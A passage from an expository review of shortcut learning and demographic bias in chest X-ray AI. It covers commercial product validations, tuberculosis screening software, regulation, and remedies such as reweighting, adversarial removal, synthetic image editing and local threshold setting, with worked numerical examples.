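| Lung masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Lung cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Masking reduced race recognition most on CheXpert, but it also lowered disease AUROC there by 0.046. Cropping lowered AUROC by only 0.004, and Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping as a simple way to reduce racial shortcut learning.

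Their results support a narrower claim, because cropping made no difference to race recognition on MIMIC-CXR. The features may hold as much information about race as before, but in a form that transfers less well to another hospital. The experiment tested whether the features encode race, not whether the models use it in diagnosis, and the gaps in disease AUROC barely changed. Cropping is easy and may remove other shortcuts, such as text in the corners, but the results give little evidence that it makes the models' diagnoses fairer.

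### Whether a model should ignore the attribute

Brown and colleagues point out that some diseases are more common in some groups, such as breast cancer in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin. Discarding information about a patient's group can make a model worse. Discarding age may also make it less fair, because a model that could not recognise age would struggle to allow for infants' relatively large hearts.

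The argument against using a patient's group is that a model may give the group too much weight and the image too little. It may then misdiagnose patients who are unusual for their group, such as a man with breast cancer. The link between group and disease may also hold at only one hospital.

The effusion example shows how much that last point matters. The table gives results for 1,000 Black patients at the threshold from that example.

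| Hospital | Model | Effusions found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% of Black patients have an effusion, as in the training data | Ignores race | 133 of 160 | 168 |
| 16% of Black patients have an effusion, as in the training data | Uses race | 116 of 160 | 95 |
| 27% of Black patients have an effusion, as among White patients | Ignores race | 225 of 270 | 146 |
| 27% of Black patients have an effusion, as among White patients | Uses race | 196 of 270 | 83 |

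At the training hospital, using race leads to 73 fewer false alarms and 17 more missed effusions. That is defensible if a missed effusion is about three times as bad as a false alarm, which is roughly the ratio the threshold implies. At the other hospital, where the difference the model relies on does not exist, using race leads to 63 fewer false alarms and 29 more missed effusions.

The difference between Black and White patients in MIMIC-CXR may largely reflect who came to that hospital and how old and ill they were. If so, it would be better for a model to use age and signs of illness directly. Brown and colleagues suggest that if an attribute is a social construct or has no known link to disease risk, almost any use of it should be treated as a shortcut. They put race in that category for their experiment.

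Gichoya and colleagues doubt that developers could build a model blind to race, because race is so hard to isolate in the image. They recommend checking every model's results by race, sex and age, and designing models to equalise outcomes. Glocker and colleagues cite work showing that a fair model sometimes needs information about group membership. Chen and colleagues want to remove features that reveal only a patient's economic position and give less weight to those linked to both economic position and disease. That would require telling these two kinds of feature apart, but their own experiments could not separate the effects of poverty on the body from differences in how the hospital took the X-ray.

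## Evidence from commercial products

Companies train the products they sell to hospitals largely on private images, so anyone checking whether a product works equally well for different patients has to rely on published tests of the finished software.

### How often published tests compare patient groups

In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) report a November 2024 search that found 545 studies validating 252 radiology products. Of these studies, 392 broke down their test patients by sex, age or race, but only 77, covering 52 products, also reported performance in those groups. Only eight reported both the racial breakdown and performance by race. Reporting of performance by group was most common in studies of chest and bone X-rays, at 30%. More than half of the products had a single validation study.

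Newer studies were no more likely than older ones to include results by group. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were about as likely to include them as other studies, but the confidence interval is wide, ranging from half the odds to nearly double. One person did the search and data collection, so some studies may be missing. JST PRESTO, a Japanese public research programme, funded the review, according to the team's university, Osaka Metropolitan University.

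An overall result leaves a lot of room for differences between groups. If a product's overall sensitivity is $S$ and a group makes up a share $x$ of the ill patients, the group's sensitivity could be as low as

$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1-S}{x}$$

If a product's overall sensitivity is 84% and women make up 47% of the ill patients, its sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14%, the typical share of Asian patients in these studies, it could be zero. These worst cases assume that the product detects every ill patient outside the group, so they show only how low the group's sensitivity could be given the overall figure.

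Many test sets are also too small to compare groups later. Walston and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a sensitivity of 95% in one sex from 85% in the other takes about 139 people with tuberculosis of each sex, and that 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined probably have too few. Detecting a five-point gap around the same average would take about 560 of each sex.

### A company's test on 20,000 examinations

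The American company Imagen Technologies makes Chest-CAD, which marks suspicious areas on a chest X-ray and assigns each to one of eight categories, such as lungs, bones or hardware. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared it for sale. A team from Imagen, with co-authors at Stanford and Mount Sinai, tested it on 20,000 examinations (Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues, 2024, *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities*). The AUROC was 0.976 overall and above 0.95 for every sex, age group and X-ray manufacturer.

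The test images came from 12 of the 15 hospitals and clinics that had supplied the training images, so this was not an external test. Seventeen radiologists labelled the training images, and apparently the same 17 labelled the test images.

The overall AUROC also pools all eight categories, which raises it for the same reason that pooling hospitals does. Radiologists marked a lung abnormality in 61% of their readings and a soft tissue abnormality in 4%. A model that scored each category by how common it is, without using the image, would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.77. Chest-CAD still performed well, with an AUROC above 0.92 in each category. But the figures for sex, age and manufacturer are probably pooled across categories too, and differences between groups look smaller when every AUROC is close to 1.

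Anderson and colleagues report the group results only as AUROCs, which do not change when all of a group's scores shift by the same amount. If the scores follow the normal distributions used earlier, an AUROC of 0.976 with equal error rates means the product misses 8% of abnormalities. In a group whose scores were all 0.3 standard deviations lower, it would miss 14%, with the same AUROC. Chest-CAD has a fixed threshold for each category, so Imagen could calculate sensitivity and false positive rates by group from the data it already has.

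The team also ran the product on 922 examinations from the NIH dataset. The AUROC was 0.975, and at the same thresholds the sensitivity was 91% and the specificity 89%, almost identical to the results of the main test. This is evidence that the product's performance carries over to another hospital, but the team gave no results by group for this test.

### Four hospitals at the manufacturer's threshold

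*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested hChestXR, a product from the Istanbul company HeviAI that carries the CE mark needed for sale in the European Union. Most of the team were radiologists at the participating hospitals, three in Turkey and one in Bulgaria. They had only the product's yes-or-no answers at its default threshold of 0.5, so they could measure errors but not AUROC.

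All 940 patients had a CT scan close in time to the X-ray. A finding counted as present if it appeared on CT and the radiologists judged it visible on the X-ray. The ranges in the table run from the lowest hospital value to the highest.

| Finding | Patients with the finding | Sensitivity, all hospitals | Sensitivity, range | Specificity, range | Positive calls that were right, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
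| Consolidation | 5–28% | 77% | 43–86% | 73–92% | 7–72% |
| Pleural effusion | 4–33% | 84% | 69–91% | 81–95% | 14–89% |
| Atelectasis | 2–28% | 64% | 56–68% | 81–100% | 5–100% |
| Nodule or mass | 4–19% | 77% | 58–83% | 83–94% | 13–69% |

Much of the variation in the last column comes from prevalence. If sensitivity and specificity were the same at every hospital, about 22% of positive calls for effusion would be correct at the hospital where effusion was rarest and 76% where it was most common.

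The product performed worse at the Istanbul hospital than prevalence alone can explain. Only 14 of the 299 patients there had a consolidation, and based on the published percentages, the product detected six and raised about 77 false alarms. For effusion, it detected nine of 13 and raised about 55 false alarms. Its false positive rates for both findings were about twice those at the other three hospitals combined. It also missed findings more often in Istanbul, so a new threshold would not fix the problem. The patients there may have had milder disease, and the hospital was the only one of the four that used a single machine model, a Siemens Ysio.

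The Istanbul study included few ill patients, and its significance tests are little help because they give a p-value below 0.001 for differences in sensitivity to atelectasis that ranged only from 56% to 68% over 143 cases. Basar and colleagues do not break the results down by sex, age or manufacturer, although 44% of the patients were women and the hospitals used machines from four manufacturers.

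### Tuberculosis software

Products that screen for tuberculosis have had more independent testing than most. The software gives each X-ray a score, and people who score above a threshold are asked for a sputum sample. A laboratory tests the sample for the bacterium, usually with a rapid molecular test called Xpert. Researchers can therefore compare the score with a laboratory result, which avoids errors in mined labels. The World Health Organization (WHO) conditionally recommends the software, on low-certainty evidence, as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* reports that WHO later invited companies to submit products for independent evaluation and approved six.

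*Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (Codlin, Dao and colleagues, 2021) tested 12 products on 1,032 people in Viet Nam, 133 of whom had a positive Xpert result. The tuberculosis organisation that led the study ran three of the products itself and got the scores for the other nine from the companies. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 products on 774 people in South Africa, 258 of whom had tuberculosis. The Stop TB Partnership ran that study with funding from the Government of Canada, and the companies had no access to the images. Three companies declined to take part.

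Three products were tested in the same versions in Viet Nam and South Africa. The table shows their results in South Africa at the thresholds that gave a sensitivity of 95.5% in Viet Nam.

| Product | Threshold | Sensitivity, Viet Nam | Sensitivity, South Africa | AUROC, Viet Nam | AUROC, South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| qXR | 0.44 | 95.5% | 83% | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| InferRead | 0.54 | 95.5% | 76% | 0.76 | 0.84–0.86 |
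| CAD4TB | 46 out of 100 | 95.5% | 66% | 0.82 | 0.84–0.86 |

All three products ranked people better in South Africa than in Vietnam, but at the Vietnamese thresholds they missed far more cases in South Africa. Codlin and colleagues had chosen those thresholds using the same people they then tested, which inflates the Vietnamese figures a little, but not by 30 points.

Earlier tuberculosis causes a different problem because it leaves scars that look like active disease. At a threshold of 0.5, the specificity of qXR in South Africa was 87% in people who had never had tuberculosis and 37% in those who had. Setting a separate threshold for each group does not make the software better at telling old scars from new disease. When Qin and colleagues set each group's threshold to detect 90% of cases, specificity was 66% in people who had never had tuberculosis and 33% in those who had. In Viet Nam,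 six of the seven best products had a significantly lower AUROC in people with earlier tuberculosis.

Age had a similar effect, probably in part because older people have more scars. In South Africa, 11 of the 12 products had higher AUROCs in people aged 15 to 34 than in those aged 55 or over. AUROCs were generally lower in people with HIV, but not significantly, and only 65 of the people with tuberculosis were known to have HIV.

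None of the seven best products in Viet Nam had a significantly different AUROC for men and women, but accuracy can still differ by sex at a given threshold. *Evaluating InferVision’s Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia* reports an AUROC of 0.81 for InferRead and significantly lower specificity in men than in women at the chosen threshold.

Codlin and colleagues also compared two X-ray machines. OXIPIT's product had an AUROC of 0.77 on images from one and 0.65 on images from the other, while Lunit's product did about equally well on both (0.79 and 0.80). The machines had imaged different groups of people, with tuberculosis present in 6% of the first group and 19% of the second, so OXIPIT's gap could come from the patients. Lunit's result is easier to interpret, because the difference in patients seems unlikely to have almost exactly offset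 a large effect of the machine.

### Setting the threshold locally

Because of results like these, WHO advises programmes to choose thresholds for their own populations. In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) screened 52,835 people in Uganda with qXR. At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, they estimate a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 95%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised sensitivity to 90% and cut specificity to 84%. They did not test the sputum of people who scored below 0.1 and assumed that 0.1% of them had tuberculosis. If the true figure were 0.3%, sensitivity at the 0.5 threshold would be 66%.

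They also tried separate thresholds by age and sex, each set where about one test in 50 would be positive.

| Group | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Men aged 15–39 | 0.47 |
| Men aged 40 or over | 0.53 |
| Women aged 15–39 | 0.52 |
| Women aged 40 or over | 0.89 |

With these thresholds, the software detected 76.9% of cases, against 75.0% for a single threshold of 0.65 with the same specificity. The gain is small and barely significant (p = 0.046). Older women need a much higher score to be referred, so the software will miss more of their cases than it would at 0.65. The aim was to find as many cases as possible with a limited number of tests, not to miss an equal share of cases in every group.

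In Manila, laboratory capacity largely decided the threshold. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) introduced CAD4TB in a mobile screening programme. MSF first chose a threshold of 25, close to the score that would refer the same proportion of people as its radiologists had, 35%. After two weeks, the software was referring 37.5%, more than the laboratories could handle, so MSF raised the threshold to 28, and eight months later to 32. After the last change, referrals fell from 33% to 25%, and the share of people found to have tuberculosis fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. The drop in tuberculosis found could be due to chance or to missed cases with scores between 28 and 32.

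### Why company results and research models can differ

Chest-CAD had an AUROC of 0.975 on NIH images, while some networks that Rafferty and colleagues trained on one public dataset did little better than chance on another. Both results can be correct because the tests differ in several ways.

Imagen's training images came from 15 sites and 11 manufacturers, so a new machine is less likely to differ much from those in the training data. The company's radiologists also relabelled the NIH images using the same definitions as in training, whereas in tests between public datasets the label definitions usually change along with the images. Chest-CAD's target, any abnormality of the lungs, is also easier to define consistently than pneumonia.

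Chest-CAD may also have gained from recognising the test site, as the pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues did. Anderson and colleagues do not give results by site, so their main test cannot rule this out. The NIH result makes it less likely that Chest-CAD relied heavily on such a shortcut.

Companies can also choose which tests to publish. Sponsorship made no clear difference to whether studies included results by group, but that finding does not cover how good the results were.

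### What regulators ask for

According to Walston and colleagues, FDA clearance or a CE mark indicates that a product performs appropriately for its intended use, but not that it is safe and unbiased in particular groups. They add that the rules do not require companies to publish their evidence in a peer-reviewed journal. A hospital may therefore be unable to see results by group even if the company gave them to the regulator.

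Regulators have made more specific demands, but these have limited force. In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that companies show that their test data represent the intended patients and report performance by subgroup, including sex, age and race. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the data used to develop and test high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to be "sufficiently representative" of the people the systems are meant for. This requirement was originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, and the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so it did not bind products on sale in 2026.

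*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) examined the package inserts of 20 products approved in Japan. None gave performance by age, sex or ethnicity, and three gave it by scanner manufacturer. One lung nodule detector's sensitivity ranged from 65% on GE machines to 69% on Canon machines, and its false positives ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient across manufacturers. Radiologists quoted in Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology* want companies to publish their thresholds as well, because changing the threshold can change which group has more errors.

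## Trials of remedies

Researchers can try to prevent bias and shortcuts by choosing and cleaning the data before training, changing what the network learns during training, or adjusting the finished model afterwards. Many trials measured the gain only on patients from the hospitals that supplied the training images.

### Documenting a dataset

The easiest remedy is for whoever releases a dataset to describe it properly. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes how STANDING Together, an international project, wrote recommendations for doing this with health datasets. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, and 194 people voted in the first of three online surveys. A meeting of 26 people then settled the final list of 29 recommendations, 18 for people who build datasets and 11 for people who use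 them.

Several of the recommendations apply directly to chest X-rays. Dataset builders should explain how they sampled patients, which groups are missing and why, and how many patients have "unknown" or "other" recorded for an attribute. They should also describe changes over time in devices and software and, where possible, name the device used for each measurement. Researchers could then check whether one manufacturer's machines took most of the X-rays of ill patients, which most of the seven datasets described at the start do not allow.

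These recommendations are based on expert agreement. Alderman and colleagues did not test whether better documentation leads to better models, and they leave it to funders and regulators to make the recommendations compulsory. The online surveys were also a weak filter, because an item was dropped only if 75% of votes were against it, and none was. The meeting required 70% in favour to keep an item and dropped three.

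### Ranking attributes by risk

A well-documented dataset may record dozens of attributes, and any of them could become a shortcut. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA, proposes a way to rank them before anyone trains a diagnostic model. The method, G-AUDIT, scores each attribute on utility, which is how much it reveals about the label, and detectability, which is how easily a network can read it from the image.

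Utility is the mutual information between the attribute $A$ and the label $Y$:

$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid A)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, its uncertainty in bits, and $H(Y\mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. For a finding with prevalence $\pi$, $H(Y)$ is $-\pi\log_2\pi-(1-\pi)\log_2(1-\pi)$. To measure detectability, the researchers train a network to predict the attribute from the image, then calculate the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. They use cross-validation, so each image's prediction comes from a network that did not train on it.

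The earlier example of two hospitals with 1,000 images each shows how the ranking works. Pneumonia appears in 30% of hospital A's images and 3% of hospital B's, or 16.5% overall, so the label has an entropy of 0.646 bits. The label's entropy is 0.881 bits within hospital A and 0.194 within hospital B, which average 0.538. The utility of the hospital attribute is the difference between 0.646 and 0.538, or 0.108 bits. The table adds view and sex, with invented pneumonia rates and network accuracies. Each attribute splits the images in half.

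| Attribute | Pneumonia rates | Utility (bits) | Accuracy of the network that predicts it | Detectability (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 30% at A, 3% at B | 0.108 | 99% | 0.92 |
| View | 22% in AP, 11% in PA | 0.016 | 98% | 0.86 |
| Sex | 17% in men, 16% in women | 0.0001 | 95% | 0.71 |

The hospital poses the greatest risk of shortcut learning and sex the smallest. A network can detect sex easily, but sex hardly helps predict pneumonia in these data. Drenkow and colleagues also adjust both numbers for chance, but the table omits this adjustment. The ranking doesn't show whether a model should use an attribute. For example, the X-ray view partly reflects how ill the patient is, so a clinician has to judge whether it is a legitimate clue.

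If hospital A has more pneumonia, a network could guess the hospital by recognising pneumonia, even if the hospitals' images otherwise looked identical. To avoid counting this as detectability, G-AUDIT trains separate networks on ill and healthy patients. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, demonstrated the problem with skin images. The researchers invented an artefact that existed only in the spreadsheet and assigned it more often to malignant lesions. Networks predicted the artefact from the images well above chance, but its measured detectability was about zero once the researchers controlled for the diagnosis.

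Pavlak and colleagues also tested whether utility and detectability predict harm. They inserted real artefacts into the images, linked them to malignancy with varying strength, and measured how far a model's AUROC fell when they reversed the link. Artefacts with higher utility caused larger drops. Among artefacts with equal utility, detectability correlated with the size of the drop, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80.

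G-AUDIT has not had a comparable trial on chest X-rays. Drenkow and colleagues applied it to skin images, clinical notes and intensive care records. In the 25,331 skin images, the riskiest attributes were the year and the image's original height and width, probably because they indicate the camera or clinic. Networks could still predict the original dimensions after the researchers resized every image. The researchers estimate that a model relying on a fully visible shortcut of the same utility could lose about 0.2 in AUROC if the shortcut's link to the label were reversed.

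The G-AUDIT paper also argues that the method would have found known X-ray shortcuts, such as chest drains, faster than people did by inspecting images. But the method can rank only attributes that someone has recorded, and at first nobody had recorded drains for ChestX-ray14.

### Automated quality control

In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) describe AutoQC, a free program that standardises grey levels, paints over printed text, crops borders and flags poor images for a radiologist to check. They developed and tested it on 21,862 X-rays, one per patient, from 39 centres in seven countries.

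The program removed all the text from 88.5% of the test images, and another 8.9% had none to remove. It wrongly painted over part of the lungs in about 0.5%, usually because of jewellery or metal on clothing. Standardising the grey levels also reduced the differences between manufacturers. The quality score was less reliable. It detected only 34% of poor images, mainly because it missed scratches and dead pixels. DICOM headers were also unreliable for identifying the view. The field that describes the image named the view in only 56.5% of files, and in 2.9% of those it would have labelled a side view as a frontal one.

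Selby and colleagues tested the benefit of removing text from X-rays by training networks to recognise frontal views. Networks trained on the original images lost accuracy when the researchers removed the text, so they had been relying on it. Networks trained on images without text did well whether the researchers had painted over the text or covered it with black boxes.

The trial did not include a disease model, so the gain for diagnosis is unknown. Any gain is probably limited, because networks can identify an X-ray's source dataset almost perfectly from lung and heart tissue alone. Processing took about 17 seconds per image on 100 processors and a graphics card, so cleaning all of MIMIC-CXR one image at a time would take more than ten weeks.

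### Pooling hospitals

Adding a second hospital's images lowered accuracy in the worst group in 47 of the 108 settings that Compton and colleagues tried. For most findings, the harm was greater when the finding was rarer at the added hospital than at the original one. Such differences in prevalence are common. For example, pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the study's MIMIC-CXR images and 1.3% of its ChestX-ray14 images.

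Researchers have tried to break the link between hospital and disease by balancing the data. They discard healthy patients' images from the hospital where the finding is rarer until its prevalence is the same at both hospitals. This can remove most of the data. ChestX-ray14 has about 1,500 pneumonia images among 113,000, so matching MIMIC-CXR's prevalence would leave about 22,000 images. The table shows how often training on two hospitals gave lower worst-group accuracy than training on one.

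| Training data | All available images | Same total number of images as one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Two hospitals, pooled | 43% of settings | 51% of settings |
| Two hospitals, pooled and balanced | 27% of settings | 16% of settings |

Balancing helped most where the prevalences differed most. It improved on plain pooling in 45 of the 47 settings where pooling had done harm, but in 12 of those 45, training on a single hospital was still at least as good. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 settings where pooling had helped, probably because it discarded useful images.

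Some of the gain may have come from a change in threshold. When few training images show pneumonia, a network gives low scores and classifies almost everyone as healthy, so its accuracy for ill patients is poor. Discarding healthy patients' images raises the scores. Lowering the original network's threshold might have had a similar effect without discarding data. Compton and colleagues also tested only on the hospitals involved in training, so their results do not show how a balanced model performs at a third hospital. Zech and colleagues' balanced cohort did best at an outside hospital, but that test had few pneumonia images.

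### Changing how the network trains

Suppose a training set of 1,000 images has 475 men with an effusion and 475 women without one, but only 25 men without an effusion and 25 women with one. An ordinary network can get 95% of the labels right by recognising sex. Four kinds of method are designed to prevent this.

Reweighting makes each image from the two small groups count 19 times as much as an image from the large ones, so sex no longer predicts the label. Showing the rare images 19 times as often has much the same effect.

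Worst-group optimisation adjusts each group's weight during training. After each step, it calculates the average loss $L_g$ in each group $g$, multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a small constant, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Groups with higher loss therefore gain weight until the network improves on them.

Adversarial removal adds a second classifier, which tries to predict sex from the network's features. The layers that produce the features train to minimise

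$$L = L_{\text{effusion}} - \lambda L_{\text{sex}}$$

so they improve when effusion becomes easier to predict and sex becomes harder. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much hiding sex matters.

Feature separation splits the features into two parts, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and predicts effusion from $z_1$ and sex from $z_2$. A penalty $D$ discourages the two parts from sharing information:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(L_{\text{effusion}} + L_{\text{sex}}\right) + \lambda D(z_1, z_2)$$

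All four methods need to know the suspected attribute for each training image. They cannot remove a shortcut that nobody has recorded.

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared several of these methods on CheXpert, using training data in which sex correctly predicted whether effusion was present in 95% of images. They tested the networks on data with no link between sex and effusion and on data with the link reversed. The table also shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict sex from the features meant for effusion (50% is chance).

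| Method | AUROC, no link | AUROC, reversed link | Sex read from effusion features | Training time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
| Oversampling rare groups | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial removal | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| Separation by distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Separation by distance correlation, with oversampling | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
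| Separation by mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |

Distance correlation and mutual information are two versions of the penalty $D$. Both are zero only when the two parts are independent.

Oversampling alone recovered nearly all the lost performance and was the fastest method. Results with the link reversed varied by three to five points between training runs, so the difference between 0.84 and 0.85 is too small to be meaningful. Müller and Berens recommend combining oversampling with distance correlation. On CheXpert, the combination's only advantage was that the features contained less information about sex, which does not by itself improve diagnosis. The combination helped more on eye scans with an artificial noise pattern, where its AUROC with the link reversed was 0.98, compared with 0.90 for oversampling alone.

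All the chest X-rays came from Stanford, so the benchmark does not show whether the gains hold at a new hospital. It also covered only one known shortcut. Müller and Berens warn that a network prevented from using one shortcut may use another.

### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* tested networks on data from other hospitals. Researchers from MIT and Emory University trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four labels, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race) and six training methods, including reweighting, worst-group optimisation and adversarial removal. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients that a network missed.

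With ordinary training, the gap for an enlarged heart was 20 percentage points between patients aged 80 or over and those aged 18 to 40. Worst-group optimisation and adversarial removal could close this gap while keeping AUROC about the same, but they worsened calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk. For "No Finding", networks with smaller gaps in missed illness had larger differences in calibration between groups, with a correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. These networks also had lower average precision and F1 scores.

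The researchers then tested the networks on five other datasets, including CheXpert, PadChest and VinDr-CXR. Networks with a high AUROC in Boston generally had a high AUROC elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. Across 16 combinations of label and attribute, the correlation between fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere was negative in five, weakly positive in three and more strongly positive in eight, reaching 0.98 for effusion and age.

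A correction that suits one hospital can create a gap at another. This example uses the earlier normal score distributions and a threshold that misses 20% of ill patients in group A. At the first hospital, group B's scores are 0.3 lower, perhaps because more patients in that group have standing X-rays. The table compares a model that makes no adjustment for group with one that learned to add 0.3 to group B's scores.

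| Model | Hospital 1, A missed | Hospital 1, B missed | Hospital 2, A missed | Hospital 2, B missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the group | 20% | 29% | 20% | 20% |
| Adds 0.3 for group B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 13% |

The corrected model is fair only at the first hospital. At the second, where the two groups' X-rays are alike, the correction creates a gap between the groups.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* gives a formula for separating the two sources of a gap at a new hospital:

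$$\text{gap}_{\text{new}} = \text{gap}_{\text{old}} + (\Delta_B - \Delta_A)$$

Here $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the changes in each group's error rate after the move. One "No Finding" network trained on CheXpert had almost no gap between women and men on that dataset. When it was moved to MIMIC-CXR, the share of ill patients it wrongly cleared rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, producing a gap of 3.2 points that making the network fairer on CheXpert could not have prevented.

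The researchers then asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose among networks with similar AUROCs. Networks whose features contained the least information about patients' demographics had smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals, on average, than networks with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Of the six training methods, adversarial removal produced the fairest results at other hospitals.

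This is a useful lead, but the evidence is weaker than the reported p-values imply. One p-value is about $10^{-94}$ for a comparison over 42 combinations of dataset, label and attribute, probably because the researchers counted resamples of the same results as independent observations. CheXpert is also the only external dataset that records race. Adversarial removal did poorly in the benchmark by Müller and Berens, but they tested it against a much stronger link and measured AUROC instead of gaps between groups.

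### Editing X-rays

Another approach is to create the counterexamples that a dataset lacks. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that edits real X-rays to add a finding. The tool adds noise to an image, then removes it with a generator trained on MIMIC-CXR that follows a text prompt such as "edema". The aim is to change the finding and leave the rest of the patient's anatomy alone.

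Two radiologists, one still in training, examined 800 edited images and judged 93% of them realistic. For six findings, the requested change appeared in 89% to 99% of images. The rate was only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, so the researchers dropped both from later experiments. The radiologists saw no unedited images, which may have made their ratings too generous.

Cooke and colleagues then used the edits to test four existing models. Adding one finding to a normal X-ray raised the scores for other findings in all four. In Google's ElixrB foundation model, the scores for pneumonia and edema rose by 58 to 75 percentile points.

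Some of these increases in the score for an enlarged heart were probably correct, not the result of a shortcut. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images to which the tool had supposedly added a different finding, and in 92% of those with added edema.

To correct the problem, the researchers trained a network on 65,315 real NIH images and 136,000 synthetic ones. The table compares its AUROC with that of a published network trained only on real NIH images.

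| Finding | PadChest, real images only | PadChest, with synthetic images | CheXpert, real images only | CheXpert, with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Edema | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Hernia | 0.80 | 0.91 | No data | No data |
| Lung mass | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

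The gain held at both new hospitals for nearly every finding, although most improvements were small. But Cooke and colleagues did not train a version of their own network without the synthetic images, so other differences between the two networks could explain part of the gain. A network trained on real images from four datasets, including PadChest and CheXpert, generally did better at both hospitals.

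Training on RoentMod's edited images can introduce new errors. Each edited image had only one added finding, and the network learned to underestimate a second finding when one was already present. About 94% of the synthetic images show some disease, so any trace left by the generator would predict disease in the training data. RoentMod targets links between findings and does not remove the marks of a hospital or scanner, though other researchers have trained generators to redraw an X-ray in another scanner's style.

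### Thresholds and training at the local hospital

A hospital that buys a finished model can still change its threshold, as tuberculosis programmes do. This corrects shifted scores but not poor ranking.

Most of the work in setting a local threshold is labelling. To aim for a sensitivity of 80%, a hospital runs the model on its own images that show the finding and picks the threshold that 80% of their scores exceed. With 100 such images, the true sensitivity could be about eight percentage points higher or lower. With 25, the margin is about 16 points. If 2% of the hospital's X-rays show the finding, collecting 100 examples means labelling about 5,000 images. Setting a separate threshold for a group that makes up 5% of patients would mean labelling about 100,000.

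Fine-tuning continues a model's training on local images, sometimes changing only the last layer. The best evidence for it in chest X-rays comes from the Thai study of tuberculosis screening, though Cohen and colleagues suspect that fine-tuned models mostly learn local labelling habits. The models can also learn local shortcuts, which would raise their scores in a test on the same hospital's patients.

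Either adjustment can go out of date when the patients or machines change. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* therefore recommends that hospitals keep monitoring performance for each patient group. It notes that the FDA does not require external validation of clinical AI models.

### Thresholds that differ by race

Separate thresholds for each race could equalise sensitivity without retraining the model. Supporters can point out that the current single threshold already misses more disease in some groups.

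The strongest objection is that patients with the same risk would get different decisions because of their race. In the effusion example, prevalence is 16% in Black patients and 27% in White patients, and the AUROC is 0.90 in each group. We assume the model's risk estimates are accurate for both groups.

| Rule | White patients flagged at a risk of | Black patients flagged at a risk of | Sensitivity, White | Sensitivity, Black |
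|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk threshold | 25% | 25% | 83% | 73% |
| Same sensitivity and false positive rate | 25% | 14% | 83% | 83% |

If the model uses one threshold for everyone, it treats Black and White patients with the same chance of an effusion alike, but it misses more of the effusions in Black patients. If it uses a lower threshold for Black patients, it flags a Black patient with a 20% chance of an effusion but not a White patient with the same chance.

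The better rule depends partly on why the prevalences differ. If Black patients at this hospital are younger and less often ill, the lower threshold sends more of them for unnecessary checks. If radiologists have missed effusions in Black patients, the risk estimates and sensitivities are both wrong, and expert relabelling would help more than either threshold rule.

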